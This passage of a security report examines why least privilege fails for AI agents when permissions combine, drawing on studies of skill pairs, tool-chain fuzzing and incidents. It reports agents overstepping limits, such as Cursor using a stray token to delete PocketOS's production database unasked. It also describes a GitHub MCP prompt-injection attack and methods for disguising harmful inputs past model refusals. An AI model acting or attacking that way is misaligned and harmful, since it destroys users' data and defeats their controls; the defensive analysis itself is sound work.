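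Spera's question can be answered quickly because the list of capabilities is fixed. Harrison and his co-authors put no limit on how many users and objects the commands may create. An agent that can open new database accounts, like the one in the opening example, or start sub-agents with their own credentials is closer to their model. A closure over the agent's current tools may leave out rights that it creates later.

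Their result does not rule out answers for particular systems. An earlier version, *On Protection in Operating Systems*, compares it to the ambiguity of grammars, where no method can decide for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, but people can still prove that the grammar of one programming language is unambiguous. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, notes that in the same year Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system in which the question can be answered in linear time. An organisation therefore has a practical reason to deny agents the right to create accounts or grant permissions, because it is much easier to work out what an agent without that right could eventually do.

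### When the task needs the combination

The salary task requires both reading the file and sending an email. The smallest set of permissions that can complete the task, $N$, is already unsafe, and removing either permission makes the task fail. Systems such as MiniScope, which look for the smallest sufficient set, would correctly return both permissions.

The company can change the task, for instance by sending the summary only to employees. Otherwise it needs a rule about where salary data may go, which neither permission contains.

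### One permission that contains many

Suppose the agent has a shell, a tool that runs any command on the computer. An inventory lists the shell as one permission, but the agent can use a single command to read the salary file, compress it and send it to a web address. In the closure model, the shell alone gives both file access and network access, so it is unsafe even without a second tool.

Jiang and colleagues built a proxy that tracks data between an agent and its tools. The attacks that still succeeded included some that used the shell. Some of these passed data from one command to the next inside a single call. In others, the agent wrote a script and then ran it. The proxy handles the call to the shell but cannot track what happens inside it.

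Here the organisation has assessed permissions at the wrong level. It can limit the shell's access to the computer as it would a user's, for example by running the shell under an account that cannot open the salary file or connect to the network.

### Permissions held at different times

Just-in-time access doesn't prevent combinations either. Suppose the agent gets permission to read the salary file from 14:00 to 14:10, and permission to send email from 15:00 to 15:10. If $A_t$ is the set of permissions it holds at time $t$, each $A_t$ is safe. But the salary figures remain in its context after 14:10, so the relevant question is whether the closure of everything it has held during the session is safe:

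$$\mathrm{cl}\Big(\bigcup_t A_t\Big) \cap F = \emptyset$$

The step-up procedure in MCP makes accumulation worse because the agent keeps its old permissions as well as the data. An agent that saves notes to a memory file can carry the data into a later session.

Restrictions on data therefore have to accumulate too. In the design by Jiang and colleagues, anything the model writes inherits the restrictions on everything in its context, because the proxy cannot determine which words influenced the output. After reading the salary file, the agent could not email an outside guest, even about lunch. The company can avoid this by starting a fresh context for each task.

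### Permissions held by different agents

Suppose an HR agent reads the salary file and writes reports to a shared folder, while a newsletter agent reads that folder and emails outside subscribers. Each agent has only the access its task needs. If the HR agent puts salary figures in a report, the newsletter agent may send them out.

Spera's test for a group of agents pools all their capabilities and looks for a minimal unsafe set. It would flag this pair, but also two agents that cannot affect each other.

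*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) defines an agent's effective autonomy to include its own permissions and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages.

To keep the analysis manageable, Parisel records only influence that spans distant parts of the organisation. The distance between permissions on two different resources is

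$$d = F \times 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

where $D$ is the depth of the smallest unit of the organisation that contains both, and $F$ is a sensitivity factor from 1 to 2. With $F = 1.75$, two resources that share only the company as a whole ($D = 0$) are 0.875 apart. Two in different departments of the same division ($D = 1$) are about 0.219 apart. Two permissions on the same resource have a distance of zero. For agents that share a resource, the system takes the largest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read, and records the link if it reaches a threshold that the organisation has set.

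A system satisfies least autonomy if no agent's effective autonomy spans more than a set distance, someone has approved every recorded link, and no linked agents form any of three dangerous patterns. The patterns are an agent influencing another whose access it can also approve, an agent influencing the one that approves its own access, and linked agents reaching two areas that policy keeps apart.

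In Parisel's example, one agent submits evidence to a review queue, and a second agent reads the evidence and decides whether to release a resource to the first. Both agents stay within their individual limits, so a reviewer who checks each permission separately could approve both, even though the first agent can influence the decision on its own request.

However, the theory can miss the simple salary leak. If the shared folder is the only thing the HR agent writes and the only thing the newsletter agent reads, the distance between those two permissions is zero, so any threshold above zero omits the link. The separate limit on each agent might still catch one of them, depending on where the folder is in the organisation. If the two agents could also message each other, the system would compare all their permissions, including the salary file and the email tool, and would probably record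 the link.

Parisel acknowledges that the analysis doesn't follow actual data or the order of events, and that it treats reading and deleting the same resource as equally distant from everything else. It also needs someone to maintain the map of the organisation, the sensitivity labels and the list of approvals. The paper demonstrates the method on an invented company, so its false-alarm rate in a real one is unknown.

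### Permitted facts that reveal a forbidden one

An agent can also disclose a salary without ever having access to the salary file. Suppose the company lets it publish average pay for any group of at least four people. In March, a team of five earns €60,000 on average. One member, Daniel, leaves, and in April the remaining four earn €58,000 on average. If nobody else's pay has changed, Daniel earned

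$$5 \times 60{,}000 - 4 \times 58{,}000 = 68{,}000$$

Both averages comply with the rule, and the company's website may well show who left. Database researchers call this the inference problem. The related aggregation problem arises when a collection is more sensitive than any item in it. For example, one employee's phone number may be harmless, but the full directory of a secret department reveals its size and structure.

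Restrictions that travel with data don't help here, because the company has cleared both averages for publication. The closure model can include a rule that the two averages and Daniel's name together reveal his salary. But somebody has to think of the rule first, and the number of possible inferences grows with every document the agent can read.

Surapani and colleagues derive seven requirements for authorising agents and map existing mechanisms onto them. The two main gaps they find are aggregation bounds, which limit what permitted actions may add up to, and enforcement while the agent is running.

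### Is the principle at fault, or its application?

AC-6 limits access by assigned task rather than by tool, so a defender of least privilege can argue that an organisation that approves tools one at a time has not applied the principle properly. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted the principle to limit interactions between privileged programs, so combinations concerned them from the start.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines least privilege for agents as the minimum privileges necessary for the current task and context, a minimum that changes as the task develops. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that organisations settled for role-based permissions because nobody could issue a person new permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text that software can read, so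 a system can work out the permissions when it assigns the work.

The defence works fairly well for the salary summary. The agent needs only average salaries to compare pay with industry benchmarks, so under a stricter reading of the task, a tool that returns averages would replace the file permission. The agent would then have no individual salaries to leak, although it could still publish two averages that together reveal Daniel's salary.

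The answer varies across the other cases:

| Failure | What permissions fitted to the task can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The task needs the combination | Reduce the data and the possible recipients | The leak, if the task needs both the sensitive data and an outside recipient |
| A shell contains many permissions | Replace it with narrow tools, or restrict its account | Programming work that needs a general shell |
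| Permissions add up over a session | Withdraw permissions and clear the context after each task | Long tasks, and follow-up requests that need the earlier context |
| Several agents hold the parts | Treat a shared workflow as one task | Agents with separate tasks that happen to share a folder |
| Permitted facts reveal another | Reduce the number of facts the agent can obtain | Inferences from facts the task needs |

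*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however capable it becomes. This is a strong argument for withholding unnecessary permissions, provided the agent has no other route to the same resource. It does not apply to permissions the task needs, and when the task needs them in combination, they are enough for the leak.

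Parkinson and colleagues list the combination of several systems among the reasons why least privilege is hard to achieve for general-purpose agents, along with varied tasks, tools chosen at run time and untrusted content. Parisel argues that the principle is insufficient but still says that it "remains necessary". The two sides therefore disagree more about what counts as a privilege than about what organisations should do.

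Least privilege forbids the leak if "send salary data outside the company" counts as a privilege, because the executives' summary doesn't require it. But no service in the example controls that privilege. The file store controls reading and the mail server controls sending, so the company has to work out what the two permissions allow together before it can apply least privilege to the combination.

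## How often do dangerous combinations arise, and what harm has followed?

The salary leak was an invented example, and the theorem behind it shows only that safe sets of permissions can combine into an unsafe one, not how often they do. Researchers have looked for such combinations in a public collection of agent extensions, in open-source applications and in recorded runs of agents, but they counted very different things.

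### Pairs of skills

ClawHub is a public registry of skills for coding agents. Each skill consists of written instructions, often with scripts, and an agent can typically use all its installed skills in one session. Most security scanners check skills one at a time. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillReact, a tool built to find out what such scanners miss.

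The researchers tried to download all 5,128 skills that their crawler listed and obtained 1,520. SkillReact searches each skill's text and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network and starting other programs, and compares the result with ten forbidden patterns. For example, reading files and sending data together form the pattern for data theft. Of these 1,520 skills, 869 (57%) matched a pattern on their own. The other 651 are "safe" only in the sense that none of them completes one of the ten patterns alone.

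These 651 skills form 211,575 pairs. SkillReact merged the capabilities of each pair, checked the patterns again and flagged 47,075 pairs, or 22.25%.

SkillReact flagged over a fifth of the pairs, but a flag doesn't establish that a pair is dangerous. The tool matches words as well as code, so it may register a skill described as "no API keys needed" as one that handles credentials. Wang and colleagues had a language model label 50 of the skills independently and measured its agreement with SkillReact on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement averaged 0.17 and was only 0.03 for file reading. The low score for file reading is a serious weakness because 72% of the flagged pairs matched the data theft pattern, which depends on that capability. Even when both capabilities are real, there may be no plausible task in which one skill's data would reach the other.

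The researchers therefore audited a sample of hits, where a hit is one pair matching one pattern. A pair can match several patterns, so the 47,075 pairs produced 78,878 hits. The researchers drew 20 hits for each of the ten patterns. Two language models from different companies judged each sampled hit, and then a person who could see both judgments made the final decision, upholding 39 of the 200.

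Some patterns are far more common than others, so the overall rate has to weight them. If $w_p$ is pattern $p$'s share of all hits and $v_p$ is the share of its sampled hits that the auditor upheld, the rate is

$$\sum_p w_p v_p = 18.2\%$$

with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%. The commonest pattern, data theft, did badly, with only 2 of 20 hits upheld. The auditor upheld 9 of 20 for privilege escalation, which requires reading environment settings and starting programs, but that pattern accounts for just 1.5% of hits.

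By this estimate, about 14,356 of the hits are real risks. Each belongs to one pair, so they involve at most 14,356 pairs, or 6.78% of the total. That ceiling is also an estimate, and it would be about 10% at the upper end of the confidence interval. Wang and colleagues also multiply 18.2% by 22.25% to get 4.05% of pairs, or roughly 8,600. This assumes that flagged pairs are real risks as often as flagged hits are. If the real risks are concentrated in pairs that match several patterns, the true share is lower.

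The audit also relied on a single auditor, who saw the two models' answers and agreed with them in all 159 cases where they agreed with each other. The auditor might have decided differently without seeing those answers. The sample contained only flagged hits, so it cannot show how many risks SkillReact missed.

Even if only 4% of pairs are risky, a user who picked ten of the 651 skills at random could expect about two risky pairs among the 45 possible. Real users don't pick at random, though, and the study does not measure which skills they install together.

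### Whether the model uses the combination

An agent that could carry out a harmful sequence may still refuse. Wang and colleagues tested this with pairs of skills that together could download, save and run a file, a sequence attackers use to install malware. They asked the models directly to download and run a file. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the download command in all 39 trials and the run command in 36.

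In a cleaner repeat with nine trials per model, Haiku issued the full sequence every time. Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download in eight trials and refused in one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine. The skills and the request were the same, so the difference came from the models.

A control experiment then kept the request fixed and changed the skills. It used six models from other companies, with three runs each:

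| Installed skills | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| First skill of the dangerous pair | 12 of 18 |
| Second skill of the dangerous pair | 11 of 18 |
| Two unrelated skills | 12 of 18 |
| The dangerous pair | 11 of 18 |

The models complied most often with no skills installed, so the dangerous pair did not increase compliance. Wang and colleagues conclude that installed skills determine which capabilities an agent can access, while the model's disposition determines whether it uses them.

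That conclusion fits the data, but the experiment tests a narrow situation. The six models in the control had no tools and only wrote answers, so their results measure willingness to comply. In the Claude trials, the agent had a shell, which can download and run a file without any skills, so the pair of skills added little to its abilities. The request also described the suspicious action openly. In the salary example, by contrast, the user asks for an ordinary summary and the leak is a side effect, so a model would have much less reason to refuse.

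Planted instructions were less effective than direct requests. In 27 trials that used abstract descriptions of capabilities instead of real skills, no planted instruction led to a forbidden tool call. But Zhang and colleagues usually succeeded with carefully disguised attacks on other models, so success probably depends heavily on how well the attacker writes.

### Vulnerable chains of tools

Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, tested 20 popular open-source agent applications, with 998 tools in total, for tool combinations that they could make fail. In one example, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable, but together they let a stranger's file run as a program on the user's computer.

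ChainFuzzer, their testing tool, searches for such chains in three stages:

1. It finds tools with a dangerous sink, meaning a point where data takes effect or leaves, such as a function that runs commands. It then works backwards to find other tools that could supply the sink's input. This produced 2,388 candidate chains.
2. It writes a request for each chain and revises it until the agent follows the chain five times in a row. This worked for 2,213 chains, with GPT-5.1 as the agents' model.
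3. It inserts a harmful input, either in the user's request or in content the agent reads, and checks whether the input takes effect at the sink. If the model refuses, ChainFuzzer disguises the input and tries again.

The result was 365 reproducible vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications. Of these, 302 needed several tools and 63 needed only one. Jiang and colleagues cite all 365 as multi-tool vulnerabilities, which overstates the number by about a fifth.

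The harmful input came from the user in 225 cases and from outside content in 140. A user who makes an agent run a command on their own laptop may gain nothing they didn't already have, but the same flaw is serious on a hosted service, where users aren't supposed to control the provider's machine. The 140 outside-content cases are closer to the confused deputy problem, since a stranger supplies the input and the agent does the damage with its own authority. Only 63 vulnerabilities overall needed a single tool, so at least 77 of those 140 needed more than one.

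These numbers show that exploitable chains are common in such applications, but they don't measure how often ordinary work triggers one, because ChainFuzzer tuned its requests to make the agent follow a chosen chain. It also disguised its harmful inputs. In a test on 100 of the vulnerabilities, plain harmful inputs took effect in 18.2% of trials and disguised ones in 88.6%.

### Joint dependencies

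Spera counted joint dependencies, which are much more ordinary than dangerous combinations. A joint dependency is a step that needs two or more other capabilities at once. In Spera's example, a travel agent can work out the best price only when it has the user's profile, the available flights and the available hotels. Spera examined 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks and found at least one joint dependency in 383 of them (42.6%). The rate was 47.4% for ToolBench and 36.5% for TaskBench.

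A rule-based program identified the dependencies in ToolBench, and two people who checked a tenth of the runs largely agreed with each other. TaskBench came with its own labels. Spera planned to repeat the count on two more benchmarks but had no results when the paper appeared.

The 42.6% includes harmless results, such as finding the best price for a holiday, so it is not a rate of dangerous runs. It is relevant because only results with two or more conditions can make individually safe sets unsafe when combined, and such results appear to be common in multi-tool work. The count does not measure how many of these results an organisation would want to forbid, and Spera states that it does not show that any safety incident occurred.

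The figures from these studies therefore describe different distances from actual harm:

| Figure | What it counts | What else harm would require |
|---|---|---|
| 42.6% (Spera) | Benchmark runs with a joint dependency | A forbidden result, and an agent that produces it |
| 22.25% (Wang and colleagues) | Pairs of skills that SkillReact flagged | Real capabilities, a plausible way to combine them, and a model that does so |
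| 18.2% (Wang and colleagues) | Flagged hits that the auditor upheld | Someone who installs both skills, and a model that combines them |
| 302 (Wu and colleagues) | Reproduced vulnerabilities that need several tools | An attacker who supplies the input, and a task that leads the agent through the chain |

### The PocketOS deletion

Evidence of harm has to come from individual cases. The best documented involves PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database on 24 April 2026 with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. PocketOS's customers lost reservations and new sign-ups, and some could not find records for people arriving to collect a car.

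Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. In Railway's account, given in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and decided that a deletion would help. It found a Railway token on the user's machine and used it to delete the disk volume that held the data. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote in a post quoted by The Daily WTF that the token was in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, and Crane said Railway had not warned that the token could also delete volumes.

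The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but its API carried them out immediately. Railway recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported, and extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

The right to delete a production volume is privileged, so A.8.2 applies. The ISO guidance calls for giving each role the minimum access it needs and for setting conditions under which that access expires. A long-lived token created for changing domains but with power over the whole account meets neither requirement. It also fails AC-6, because no assigned task required deleting data. A review under AC-6(7) might have caught this if the reviewer had known that the token existed and what it could do.

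Abdelwahab writes that "the right scope existed" but that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Railway's tokens can cover an account, a workspace or a single project, and a project token can be limited to one environment, such as production or testing. As he describes them, these levels limit where a token works, but not which operations it allows. If the web domains and the database were in the same project and environment, a project token might have allowed the same deletion. The task needed a token that could only change domains. The closest option he describes is OAuth, which lets a user grant an outside application more specific permissions.

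### A deletion by a platform's own agent

Railway also offers a built-in agent, which Abdelwahab says asks the user to review all destructive operations before carrying them out. But in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a complaint on Railway's support forum, the customer johanstivenrengifo reports that the agent was asked to analyse a connection error and deleted the database and the disk behind it, then set up an empty replacement. The disk had held about 400 MB of backups of a production database.

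This is one customer's unconfirmed account, and it doesn't show whether the agent had asked for approval. If it is accurate, the agent used authority the platform had given it, not a stray token, so keeping credentials off users' machines would not have helped. Finding the cause of a connection error requires only reading settings and logs, so under AC-6 the agent would not have had permission to delete. Under A.8.2, the deletion was privileged work that no approved change called for.

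### The AWS disruption

The facts of a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, are disputed. According to a Reuters summary, the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes. Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours.

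Amazon confirmed an interruption but attributed it to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second event at AWS "entirely false", according to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*.

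A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting, and that the engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected". Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through manual action.

Whether the AI or the user was to blame makes little difference under the two controls. A role with more permissions than its holder needs fails AC-6 whether a person or an agent uses it, and A.8.2 requires the organisation to restrict who receives such a role. The words "than expected" also suggest that nobody had recently compared the role with its purpose, as AC-6(7) requires. Amazon's defence is therefore an admission that it had not achieved least privilege in this case. After the outage, AWS introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which resembles the approval process in the ISO guidance.

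### The GitHub demonstration

The last case is a research demonstration, not a theft. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed how a malicious issue in a public repository could lead an agent to leak data from its user's private repositories. The agent was connected through GitHub's MCP server and could access the user's whole account. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that the attack did not exploit a bug in the server.

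Users could have prevented the leak by carefully checking each action before approving it. However, DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers suspected many users choose to "always allow" the agent's requests.

The relevant clause is AC-6 itself, because reading a public repository's issues doesn't require access to private repositories. A.8.2 barely applies, because it covers privileged access rights, and developers ordinarily have permission to read their own private code and post to their own public repositories. An organisation that reviewed only privileged rights would therefore have found nothing wrong.

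### Excess privilege and composition

These cases can be sorted by whether the agent's task needed all the permissions the agent used to cause the harm. If any were unnecessary, least privilege would have prevented the harm, unless the agent had another way to cause it. If all were necessary, the problem lies in combining permissions the task needed.

| Case | Permission outside the task | Classification |
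|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Deleting a production volume | Excess privilege |
| Railway's built-in agent | Deleting a database and its disk | Excess privilege, if the customer's account is accurate |
| AWS | Whatever made the role broader than expected | Excess privilege, on Amazon's own account |
| GitHub demonstration | Reading private repositories | Excess privilege for this task, composition for some others |

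Whether restricting permissions can prevent an attack like the GitHub one depends on the agent's task. A token that could only read the one repository would have prevented that attack, but Parkinson and colleagues note that the user's next task might require writing code, and the one after that might require access to another repository. If a developer asks the agent to answer public issues using design notes from a private repository, the agent needs to read strangers' issues, read the private notes and post in public. An attacker who plants an instruction in an issue can use those same permissions to publish the notes.

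*GitHub MCP Exploited* calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", which is close to the combination that the Agents Rule of Two forbids. Limiting the token to the two repositories would still reduce the damage, because the agent could not leak anything from the developer's other projects.

Excess privilege was the main fault in the PocketOS deletion, but a combination of abilities also played a part. A coding agent ordinarily needs to read files and often needs to send requests over the network. Because one of those files contained a powerful token, the two abilities together let the agent delete the database. Limiting the token to domain changes or storing it out of the agent's reach would have prevented the agent from deleting the database this way.

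None of the four cases resulted purely from a combination of permissions, but this doesn't show that such failures are rare. An organisation notices a missing database within minutes, but it may never notice a leak through permitted calls, because those calls produce valid log entries and no error message.

### Why the incidents give no rate

Nobody has published the number of agents that held similar permissions and did no harm, so the rate of harm can't be calculated. The number of harmful incidents is also unknown, because cases become public haphazardly. A newspaper reported the December AWS outage in February, based on anonymous sources. Railway published its account after the PocketOS story had spread on social media. Invariant Labs presented its finding as one of the first discoveries made by its own security scanner.

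Cloud providers could produce better figures from their own records. Railway now holds deleted volumes for 48 hours, so it could count the deletions made through its API and the number that customers reverse. It would still have to distinguish agents from ordinary scripts, which is difficult when both use the same kind of token. In the PocketOS case, Railway's API handled the agent's request the same way it would have handled one from an automated deployment job.

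## Can controls on data flow and on combinations close the gap?

Least privilege would have prevented most of the harm in those incidents, but it would not prevent the salary leak, because the agent needs both the salary file and the mail server to send the executives their summary. Both catalogues also have controls on where data may go and which duties one party may combine.

### Flow and duties in the two catalogues

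AC-4, information flow enforcement, requires an organisation to "enforce approved authorizations for controlling the flow of information" within a system and between connected systems, based on flow policies the organisation writes itself. NIST distinguishes this from deciding who may access information. AC-4 can therefore restrict where salary figures go even when the agent is allowed to read the salary file under AC-6. The company would need a written policy that salary data stays inside the company, and software that checks each outgoing email against that policy. An instruction in the agent's prompt would not be enough, because the model might not follow it.

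AC-4 has 30 enhancements in force. Open Security Architecture's *AC-04 Information Flow Enforcement* lists the control itself in the moderate and high baselines, but only one enhancement, AC-4(4), in any baseline. AC-4(4) is in the high baseline and stops encrypted information from bypassing flow controls. NIST extends it to encoded data that filters do not recognise. This extension matters for agents because a model can easily rewrite a salary table in a form that a keyword filter would miss.

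AC-4(1) would help more with the salary email. It requires labels on data, sources and destinations, which the system compares before allowing a transfer. One of NIST's examples is a personal dataset tagged to forbid combining it with other kinds of data, which comes close to the inference problem described earlier. Most of the other enhancements concern specialised products that pass data between security domains. NIST notes that off-the-shelf software generally lacks these capabilities.

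An organisation could therefore meet the moderate baseline with firewalls and network rules. These would let the salary email through, because the mail server is supposed to send mail.

AC-5, separation of duties, requires an organisation to document which individuals' duties must be separated and to set access rights accordingly. NIST adds that violations can span several systems, so organisations should consider all their systems together. This matters for an agent with credentials for four systems. If it can both turn off the review rule on the code host and merge a change, it can do alone what the company meant two people to do.

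Splitting the work between two agents may not restore the separation. AC-5 reduces the risk of abuse "without collusion", on the assumption that two people would have to conspire. Two agents that run on the same model and read the same malicious email can make the same mistake without conspiring. Real separation requires giving the second agent different inputs or replacing it with a person.

The ISO counterpart is A.5.3, which AuditFront's *ISO 27001 A.5.3* quotes as "Conflicting duties and conflicting areas of responsibility shall be segregated." Small organisations often lack the staff to do this. According to ISMS.online's *What is Control 5.3 Segregation of Duties?*, they can use activity monitoring, audit trails and management supervision instead.

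The table matches controls to each other in the same way as Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022*. The ISO titles come from the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022), an edition identical to ISO/IEC 27002:2022.

| NIST control | Closest ISO controls | Application to the company assistant |
|---|---|---|
| AC-4 Information flow enforcement | Information transfer (A.5.14), information access restriction (A.8.3), data leakage prevention (A.8.12), and controls on networks and web filtering (A.8.20, A.8.22, A.8.23) | A policy on which data may go to which recipients, and software that applies it to each tool call |
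| AC-5 Separation of duties | Segregation of duties (A.5.3) | A list of operations that no single agent may combine, and permissions that match it |

An organisation certified under ISO 27001 has already had to include or exclude each of these ISO controls in its Statement of Applicability. It still has to decide how the included controls apply to agents.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

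One way to apply AC-5 to agents is to forbid a few dangerous combinations. The best-known, which came up in the GitHub demonstration, is what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two (2025) turns this into a limit. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: untrusted input ($U$), sensitive data or systems ($S$), and a way to communicate externally or change something ($X$). Meta allows all three only under human supervision. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes such as deleting a file.

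The rule takes little work to apply. A reviewer with 40 tools makes 120 yes-or-no judgements, three for each tool, instead of examining 9,880 combinations of three tools.

As in elastic least privilege, the system that Parkinson and colleagues proposed, the properties have to stay with the session after the agent loses the permission that introduced them. Let $\Pi_t$ be the set of properties the session has acquired by time $t$, and let $p$ be the properties of a permission the agent requests. The system refuses the request if

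$$\{U, S, X\} \subseteq \Pi_t \cup p$$

Suppose the agent uses just-in-time access and never holds two permissions at once:

| Time | Event | Properties of current permissions | Properties of the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Agent reads the salary file | $S$ | $S$ |
| 14:10 | Permission to read it expires | None | $S$ |
| 14:20 | Agent reads a consultant's email about pay | $U$ | $S$, $U$ |
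| 14:30 | Permission to read the mailbox expires | None | $S$, $U$ |
| 15:00 | Agent requests permission to send email | $X$, if granted | $S$, $U$ and $X$, if granted |

A system that checked only current permissions would grant the last request. Conventional dynamic separation of duties has this weakness because it restricts only what a user may activate at the same time. In the design by Parkinson and colleagues, the session ends only when the system discards the agent's context, so the agent cannot clear its record by asking for a new session. Its sub-agents inherit the properties.

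This still doesn't track data that the agent passes to an unrelated agent. If the HR agent writes salary figures to a shared folder, the newsletter agent that reads the folder doesn't acquire $S$ unless somebody has labelled the folder sensitive.

The rule also forbids a good deal of useful work while permitting some harmful actions:

| Task | $U$ | $S$ | $X$ | Permitted without supervision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
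| Summarise public issues for the user | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Answer a customer's email using the account record | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Arrange a meeting by email using a private calendar | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fix private code after reading a public bug report | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Email outside advisers a salary summary based on internal files | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete a production database by mistake | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

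The three forbidden tasks are among the main reasons to buy an assistant. The rule permits the last two because it is a defence against prompt injection, and neither involves an attacker. The rule would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion. An organisation can add rules for such cases. Parkinson and colleagues mention rules on a single property, such as one that forbids deleting a repository under any circumstances.

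A company can make some forbidden tasks possible by splitting them between two sessions, like the separate reading and acting agents described earlier. An attacker may have influenced the request that the second session receives, so it is debatable whether that session has untrusted input. It does under the inheritance rule for sub-agents. The other option is to have a person approve the reply, which brings back the approval fatigue that Anthropic measured.

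### How ChainCaps tracks permitted destinations

The Rule of Two applies to whole sessions. ChainCaps, the proxy that Jiang and colleagues built, instead limits each piece of data to a set of permitted destinations, such as the user's screen, a folder or a range of web addresses. When a tool combines several inputs, the result may go only to destinations permitted for every input.

Let $B(x)$ be the set of permitted destinations of value $x$. Its source determines the initial set, so the salary file might start with three destinations and a public web page with all of them. If tool $t$ uses inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$ to produce $y$, then

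$$B(y) = \mathrm{Pass}(t) \cap B(x_1) \cap \cdots \cap B(x_k)$$

where $\mathrm{Pass}(t)$ is an upper limit on where the tool's output may go. Before each call that sends or changes something, ChainCaps works out which destination the call needs. It allows the call only if that destination is in the set of every value that contributed to the call.

Suppose data can go to five destinations: the user's screen, the HR folder, email inside the company, email outside it, and web requests. Company policy limits salary data to the first three. The summarising tool adds no restrictions.

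| Step | Permitted destinations of the result |
|---|---|
| Fetch pay benchmarks from the web | Screen, HR folder, inside email, outside email, web |
| Read the salary file | Screen, HR folder, inside email |
| Summarise both | Screen, HR folder, inside email |
| Email the summary to a list with outside advisers | Needs outside email, so ChainCaps refuses |

If the company removes the advisers from the list, the same email goes through. ChainCaps permits the useful part of the task, which withdrawing either the file permission or the email permission would block.

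ChainCaps derives the required destination from the call's arguments, so it can miss data leaving the company through a mailing list. If the list's address ends in the company's own domain, the call looks like internal email unless someone has recorded that the list has outside members.

The order of the steps also matters, because everything the model writes inherits the restrictions on all the data already in its context. If the company has classed web requests as a way to send data out, an agent that reads the salary file first can no longer fetch the benchmarks. The restriction closes a real leak, but it makes an ordinary task fail for a reason the user may not understand.

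ChainCaps formally guarantees that combining calls cannot give data a new destination. If it allows a call without a special exception, every source that contributed to the call was originally allowed to reach that destination. This holds because a value starts with the set of destinations its source allows, and each later step can only keep or shrink that set. ChainCaps thus applies the attenuation rule from delegated tokens to data instead of agents.

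Jiang and colleagues state three conditions: the relevant calls must go through the proxy, the data must move in a way the proxy can see, and the descriptions of sources and tools must be correct.

### The ChainCaps trial

The trial used 82 tasks that Jiang and colleagues designed to stress the system. Of these, 56 contained attacks from 12 categories, including mixing restricted with public data, stealing files and running planted code. The other 26 were ordinary work, such as writing reports or sending approved messages. Five models attempted each task with real tools, three times with ChainCaps and three times without it. An attack counted as successful if restricted data reached a forbidden destination, or if the agent used that data to authorise a forbidden action.

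| Model | Successful attacks without ChainCaps | Successful attacks with ChainCaps | Ordinary tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0% | 96% |

Each model made 168 attempts at the attack tasks in each condition, so 4.8% is about eight successes. Without ChainCaps, the models completed all the ordinary tasks. The proxy added a median of 0.13 milliseconds to each tool call. When the researchers replayed recorded calls through the proxy, it blocked all 46 attacks adapted from two other benchmarks. It also blocked all 14 attempts by testers to evade it.

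The reduction is large and consistent across models from three companies. But Jiang and colleagues built both the defence and the main test, and they warn that the tasks are deliberately difficult and don't represent ordinary business use. The trial shows that ChainCaps can enforce a good policy against these attacks, but it can't show what share of attacks an ordinary company would stop.

The quality of the descriptions made the biggest difference. ChainCaps needs a manifest for each tool, a file that lists the sources it reads, the destinations it can reach and the limit on its output. In a separate test, the researchers varied only the care with which people had written the manifests:

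| Manifests | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Written naively | 27.3% | 50% |

The attack figures match ten and three out of eleven, so the test may have been small. Still, the drop is too large to ignore, and poor manifests also stopped half of the ordinary work. A likely mistake would be to label the web tool as read-only. The tool would then pass every check while sending out salary data in the URLs it requested.

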